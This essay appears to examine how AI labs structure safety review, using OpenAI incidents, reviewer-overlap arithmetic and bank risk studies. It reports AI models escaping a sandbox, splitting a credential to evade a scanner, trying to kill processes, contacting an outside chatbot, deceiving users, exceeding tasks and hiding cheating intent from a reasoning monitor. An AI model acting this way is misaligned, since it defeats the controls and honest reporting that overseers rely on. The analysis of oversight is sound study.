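The update looked good in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impressions against favorable results. The company released the update in late April and began withdrawing it within days.

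The user trial probably gave the company false reassurance because it had the same weakness as the training. Training had rewarded answers that people liked, and the trial measured whether people liked the answers, so flattery would do well in both. The expert testers used their own judgment, which made their evidence more independent, but they had no power to delay the launch.

OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics were good. This rule gives reviewers more influence without moving anyone to a different team.

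### The persistent model of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that it had paused during limited staff use. The model exposed a different weakness in final tests. OpenAI had built its tests for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one kept trying.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

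In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while the program was running. A reviewer who looked at each action separately might have approved them all.

OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and fixing this required people who could change the training. Training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. To test its new monitoring, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop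 on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out.

These replays were useful for checking the repair, but they were a weaker test of how the model would behave in new situations, because OpenAI chose them from known failures and had used failures from the same period to design its new tests and safeguards. Better evidence came from the weeks after staff regained access, when the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, though this depends partly on the new monitor detecting such attempts.

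### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI now requires one review before employees start using a model for ordinary work and another before its public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the three stages of OpenAI's safety measures.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
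| Research | Isolated training and test environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and company code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| External deployment | Products for the public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | None, though monitoring continues |

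Before staff use the new model, the company's tests include replaying records of earlier work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model tends to behave. The Safety Advisory Group may also examine decisions at each stage.

The review before staff use moves one inspection to a point when a mistake affects fewer people, but the model has already had most of its training by then. During the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Research models haven't completed their safety training, and some research uses thousands of agents at once.

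In September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in a training task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to give the order, so the people watching a training run need the authority to act quickly.

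In August, OpenAI also began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. These methods include rewards that better detect unsafe behavior and training that makes models more honest about what they have done.

### Models that never launch

A lab that reviews models only at launch will never review a model it keeps for internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected such models to become more common, because a company may gain more by using its best system to automate its own research than by selling it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model of this kind.

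Stix and colleagues proposed testing advanced models before internal use for signs of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want. They also proposed limiting which employees can use a model and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules. The company would also share information about its internal models with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies.

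The proposal draws on the rules for other dangerous research, such as work on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where safety requirements can apply long before there is a product to sell. OpenAI's review of models before staff use them follows the same principle, but the proposal goes further by creating bodies dedicated to internal use. Without them, the researchers who are eager to use a new model may also be the ones who decide whether it is safe enough to use.

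### Twelve flaws or twenty-seven

Suppose a model would have 100 flaws if nobody did any safety work. Work during training removes 70 of them. Independent reviewers then find 60% of the remaining 30, which is 18. The lab fixes those and releases the model with 12 flaws.

Now suppose the reviewers use the same tests as the training team and have learned to worry about the same things, so they find only 10% of the remaining flaws. They find 3 of the 30 and the released model has 27, so the lab has paid for a second round of safety work that added little to the first.

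The second group of reviewers may be as skilled as the first. In the table below, each group would find 60 of the original 100 flaws if it worked alone.

| Reviewers | Found among the 70 that training removes | Found among the 30 that training misses | Flaws left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the training team's blind spots | 57 | 3 | 27 |
| Make unrelated mistakes | 42 | 18 | 12 |
| Look for what the training team tends to miss | 36 | 24 | 6 |

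A lab should judge reviewers by how many flaws they find that the training team missed, because all three groups would score equally on the total number they can find. This count also affects where the lab should spend money. If the reviewers share the team's blind spots, improving the training work so that it removes 80 flaws instead of 70 would still leave 18 at release. Finding reviewers with unrelated blind spots instead would leave 12.

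Real flaws differ in seriousness, so a lab might prefer reviewers who find two dangerous flaws to reviewers who find ten minor ones. Mistakes are also rarely independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million tests. Although the programmers had not copied each other, several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

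Shared blind spots can make a model look safer than it is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. A lab could similarly have both groups examine the same early model separately. If the training team finds 70 flaws, the reviewers find 60, and 42 are on both lists, the estimated total is 70 × 60 / 42, or 100. The two groups have found 88 different flaws, so about 12 remain. But if the model has 100 flaws and shared blind spots lead the groups to find more of the same ones, with 57 on both lists, the estimated total is only about 74. The groups have found 73, so the lab will conclude that one flaw remains when there are 27.

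Safety work during training and review at the end complement each other only to the extent that they make different errors. It helps if the reviewers work for another organization, but they also need different methods. OpenAI's outside assessors include Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, and METR, which is better known for testing what models can do. These two are more likely to notice different problems than two companies that run similar tests. But if both rely on the same logs from OpenAI, both will miss whatever the logs leave out.

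### Training on the test

A lab can also lose the benefit of an independent review by training the model on the reviewers' tests. Suppose the training team gets the tests early and keeps training until the model passes. Of the 18 flaws that the tests would have exposed, nine disappear. The other nine remain, but the model learns not to show them on similar tests. The review therefore misses all 21 flaws that the model now has, including 12 that the tests would not have exposed anyway.

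Monitors can lose their value in the same way. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.

Labs often fix the failures they discover by training on them, so they can't simply forbid the practice. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model's performance on tests based on real incidents made the model behave more safely in use. Once a lab has used a test this way, it needs a new one to check whether the fix works more widely.

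One solution is for reviewers to share only some of their tests. If they have 200 tests for flattery, they could give the training team 100 and keep the other 100 private. A model that passes 95% of the shared tests but only 60% of the private ones has probably learned to pass the shared tests more than to avoid flattery in general. The reviewers would report the general problem without revealing the private questions. They would also replace some private tests after each review, because repeated scores on the same tests give the training team clues about them.

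A safety specialist inside the training team knows the model's weaknesses best and could write excellent private tests, but might also help design the rewards that those tests are meant to check. The lab could instead ask the specialist to describe likely weaknesses and have someone outside the team write the tests. The outsider would need to add some problems that the specialist had not thought of, or the review would miss the same weaknesses the specialist did.

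## What the evidence shows about influence

A lab can count the flaws its reviewers find, but it is much harder to tell whether moving those reviewers to another part of the company gave them more influence, because nobody sees what the company would have done otherwise. Most of the research relies on interviews. The remaining evidence consists of some statistics from other industries, a few public events, and accounts from people involved.

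### 161 studies and two experiments

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams had too few people, and companies tended to assign engineers to the main models first. Practitioners often had to fit their tests into deadlines and budgets set by model or product teams, so they checked for bias only superficially. Leaders resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and some staff moved to jobs with better resources.

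This finding is hard to dismiss because so many studies report it. But 106 of them used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning how a request fails but poor for comparing structures, because someone who lost an argument inside a product team can't know whether a central team would have won it.

The figure of 120 also counts studies, not companies. It does not show that three-quarters of companies neglect this work, because researchers who study obstacles ask about obstacles, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take part. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. However, these ties probably did little to produce the main finding, since it is unflattering to large technology companies.

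The limited research on frontier labs is a bigger gap. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research on labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Executives may listen to safety staff more when they fear a catastrophe than when they fear a fine, but they may also feel more pressure to release a model before a competitor does.

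According to the review, studies since 2023 have found more specialized jobs, more routine fairness tests and better documentation, which some employees' performance targets now include. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still reported that the work lacked time, staff and support. Companies can therefore create safety jobs without giving the people in them much influence. Staff who have learned more about the subject may also notice shortages they used to overlook, so continued complaints don't prove that nothing improved.

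Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name someone responsible for the results, provide dedicated staff, and set out how to escalate a concern and who decides. They also want the work built into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions. This is sensible advice, but it comes mainly from what practitioners said was missing, not from comparing companies that had these things with similar companies that didn't.

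### Review boards and vetoes

Rakova and colleagues asked more directly about structure when they interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it outside their official duties. Several said that nobody was accountable for the work, and one described colleagues asking whose job it was.

Some interviewees described arrangements that were starting to help. Their companies divided accountability among the teams that worked on a product from start to finish, and held each team to what it had promised. They also had internal review boards and a way to escalate problems to management. These practices complement each other, because a team responsible for its own work still needs somewhere to send a dispute. But these are reports of what interviewees found helpful, and Rakova and colleagues did not measure whether these companies'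 products were any safer.

A review board also needs the power to act. Deng and colleagues found that such boards were still rare, and that existing ones often lacked clear authority, resources or a connection to development. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups proposed a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. They wanted it available at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members.

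Letting each of many safety staff veto a launch would give them influence, but it would also block more harmless products. Suppose 20 people can each stop a product, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A lab could instead let many people pause a launch for a few days but let only one committee stop it for good.

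### Risk managers in American banks

Much stronger statistical evidence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks with more powerful risk managers suffered smaller losses. They studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

They read the banks' public filings and combined six facts about each bank into a yearly index:

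- whether it had a chief risk officer for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

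They combined these six facts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that best captures how the facts vary together. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index one year had lower tail risk the next. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread among banks, went with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk in the simplest comparison and a 13.2% reduction when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. The larger reduction would lower the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

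Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk managers and take fewer risks, in which case the risk managers might have no effect. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that stays the same, but it doesn't rule out that a bank became more cautious and then changed both its risk managers and its investments.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a reason a bank's index might rise without a change in its own attitude to risk. Risk management became stronger across the industry between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in US banking law. They predicted each bank's later index from the average increase at other banks of similar size, and banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. The result was the same in another test that accounted for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years.

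These tests make it less likely that caution alone explains the result, but they assume that what happened at the other banks has no other link to a bank's later losses. That assumption could be wrong, because banks of similar size may share customers, investments and regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli think another link is unlikely, partly because the crises of 1998 and 2007 had such different causes. They conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result, and they acknowledge that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

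It is also unclear how the risk managers reduced losses. The most direct sign that they restrained a particular kind of bet would have been a link between a higher index and smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. That link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities.

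### What carries over to AI labs

The bank study measures the standing of the head of risk and the board committee, and does not compare central teams with embedded ones. A bank could seat every risk manager beside the traders and still score well if its head of risk were powerful. For a lab, the result supports giving the head of safety a senior position, wherever the rest of the safety staff work. By this standard, an important question about OpenAI's July 2026 merger is whether it gave the head of safety more or less standing among the executives.

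The title of chief risk officer alone probably gives its holder little influence. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, but many of them suffered heavy losses that year. In 2009, fewer than half of them had the risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

A lab can't tell from the study which part of the index to copy. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a statistically significant link to tail risk. The full index may capture something about a bank that no single item does. Giving the head of safety a large raise might therefore not reduce a lab's risk.

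An outsider could try to score AI labs in a similar way, by asking whether one person heads safety for the whole company, how senior and well paid that person is, and how often an expert board committee meets. Much of this information is private at companies that don't sell shares to the public. There are also too few frontier labs for the same statistical analysis. Ellul and Yerramilli had hundreds of yearly observations, and daily share prices that reflected losses. Serious AI accidents are rare, so a lab with weak safety staff could go years without one. Many of the people an accident would hurt own no shares in the company, so its share price would not reflect all the harm.

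Banks that suffered unusually large falls in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks in the following years, and their index stayed lower. They seem to have returned to their usual way of doing business, which should worry labs that have just had an incident. OpenAI introduced many new safeguards after its models attacked Hugging Face, but it will take a few years to learn whether they last.

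### The shelved Astra release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and had described as state of the art in areas including software engineering and science. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within its authorized task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

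This is good evidence that safety tests can affect a launch. The original plan, the problem and the new plan are all public, which is unusual. It happened about two months after OpenAI placed its safety teams under research, so the merger did not prevent safety staff from stopping a release.

The decision doesn't show that the merger helped. It came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and four weeks after it gave Astra its first "Critical" rating. Another agent had escaped its training environment that month. Journalists were following the company closely, and Jain was new to the job. Any of these could have made executives more careful, even with a separate safety team.

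There may not have been much of a dispute either. Kanchwala reported that OpenAI expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex. Customers don't want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so product managers had their own reasons to hold it back. They could also keep selling an earlier model that did better on both tests.

A short calculation shows how little this event can settle. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the merger strengthened or weakened the safety staff. Because of the recent incidents, they think OpenAI would shelve a model like this 90% of the time if safety staff had become stronger, and 70% of the time if they had become weaker. After hearing the news, they should put the chance that the merger strengthened them at

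0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

In a year with no recent incident, the two chances might be 40% and 10%, and the same news would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. Stopping a release when outsiders aren't paying attention is therefore much better evidence about a lab's structure, though they are also less likely to hear of it.

### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's board safety committee had formally requested two delays has a similar problem, because he gave it in May 2026, two months before the merger. Supporters of separate safety teams and supporters of embedding can therefore each point to a delayed model at the same company.

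Kolter testified under oath and described specific actions, so his account deserves more weight than a general promise to take safety seriously. But he had a reason to present the committee as effective, since he chairs it and OpenAI was defending itself in court. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but noted how little is known about when and why the committee used its powers. Two delays would show more influence in 12 launches than in 60, and a delay of three months would show more than one of three days.

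Kolter's statement that nobody resisted may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays they will readily accept. The committee's influence would be easier to judge if it had insisted on something the company badly wanted to avoid.

The committee's power also comes partly from outside the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured an agreement that the committee could require safeguards and halt releases. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Kolter sits only on that board, but as of September 2026 the other directors also sat on the board of the business. If executives listen to Kolter because state officials might ask questions, another lab could not get the same result by copying the committee alone.

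### A resignation and a reply

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

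Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). He repeated in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety and security practices.

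The two statements can both be true, because a company can improve its safeguards and still release models faster than the safeguards improve. OpenAI's reply was too general to answer the charge about pace. It could have answered by disclosing how many days safety staff had to test each model, and how that number had changed.

Robinson was in a good position to judge the last weeks before a launch, because he had to describe the tests and safeguards in writing a dozen times. He may have known less about what safety staff changed during training. His testimony is therefore better evidence about whether launches were rushed than about whether embedding works.

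He also blamed the culture more than any missing rule, which challenges the idea that a better organization chart would solve the problem. He was at OpenAI for the whole life of the Superalignment team and for the July merger. An interviewer could ask him under which arrangement colleagues changed the most decisions, and ask for an example from each arrangement.

### Whom the public hears from

Much of what outsiders know about safety staff comes from people who have left. They are free to speak, and some gave up valuable jobs to do so, but they are not representative of their colleagues.

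Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, and 40 of them think managers ignore their advice. In one year, 12 of these 40 leave, along with eight of the other 160. Six of the 12 speak publicly, but only one of the eight does, because people who leave a good job have little to say about it. Six of the seven people the public hears from, or 86%, are therefore critical, though only 20% of the whole staff shared their view.

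The six may still be right. The people who left may have seen the most serious disputes, and one accurate account of an ignored warning matters even if 160 colleagues never had one ignored. The example shows only that the number of public critics doesn't reliably indicate how common their experience was.

Relying on current employees would create the opposite bias. They may fear for their jobs or their company shares, and the company usually chooses which of them speak to journalists. Captured staff may also sincerely see nothing to complain about.

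A better method is to interview the same people more than once. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast in which 26 practitioners, interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023, saw a broader shift toward treating AI ethics as important. An outside researcher could interview a lab's safety staff before and after a reorganization, including those who leave. Asking about specific requests rather than general satisfaction would help, because the researcher could check with colleagues and in documents whether a request succeeded.

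### A log of safety requests

A lab could collect that information directly by keeping a log of what its safety staff ask for, such as a change to a reward, a repeated test, a postponed launch or more compute. Each entry would record the existing plan, the date of the request, who decided, what they decided and when, and how much money, compute or delay the request required. Three months later, someone would check whether the promised change had happened. With such a log, people would not have to rely on anonymous sources to learn how often executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

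The share of requests that managers accept can mislead, even though it is the obvious result to look at. Suppose a lab moves its safety staff into model teams and compares that share in the six months before and after the move.

| | Accepted before the move | Accepted after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Requests causing less than a day's delay | 18 of 20 (90%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Requests causing a longer delay | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
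| All requests | 24 of 40 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The overall share of requests that managers accepted rose from 60% to 80%, yet they accepted a smaller share of both the easy requests and the demanding ones. The overall share rose only because staff made fewer demanding requests. If each accepted request in the second row delayed a launch by ten days, those requests caused 60 days of delay before the move and ten afterward.

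That drop could be good or bad. Embedded staff may have found problems early, when they were easy to fix, which is the main promise of embedding. Or they may have stopped asking for delays because they expected a refusal or had come to share the team's view. The log doesn't show which happened. To find out, the lab would need outside specialists to examine a sample of models from each period without knowing which period they came from. If the later models have fewer serious flaws, the staff were probably fixing problems earlier, but if they have more, somebody should have asked for a delay.

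The samples will often be small. With 40 requests before the move and 50 after, the 20-point rise has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a smaller rise could easily be chance. Six expensive requests are too few to support any conclusion, so a lab would have to read about each one or wait for more.

A before-and-after comparison would have the same weakness as the Astra case. If an agent attacks another company in the same month as the reorganization, managers will probably accept more requests everywhere. The lab can allow for this by moving staff into only half of its model teams at first, ideally chosen at random. Suppose the share of accepted requests rises from 60% to 80% in those teams and from 60% to 75% in the others. The incident, or something else that affected the whole company, probably explains about 15 points of the 20-point rise, and the reorganization explains the other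 five.

OpenAI can no longer run this test on its merger. It could still reconstruct part of a log from old messages, test reports and launch plans, but this would underestimate the influence of embedded staff, who settle many issues in conversation. A lab could reduce this problem in future by asking everyone on a model team, for one week each month, to list the changes they made because of a safety concern, however small.

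Someone other than the head of safety or the product leads should keep the log, since both would have a reason to make it look good. Staff may also pad it with trivial requests once they know executives are counting them. The log can also become a formality. Deng and colleagues cite research on American employers that adopted formal procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts treated the procedures as evidence of good conduct even when the employers' practices had not changed.

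Outside assessors could guard against this by picking entries at random and checking them against the training code or the launch date. The lab could then publish the totals without revealing anything about its models. Not For Private Gain calls for something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI's annual report on its mission would disclose when and how the board's safety committee required safeguards or delayed a model, and what staff and money the committee had.
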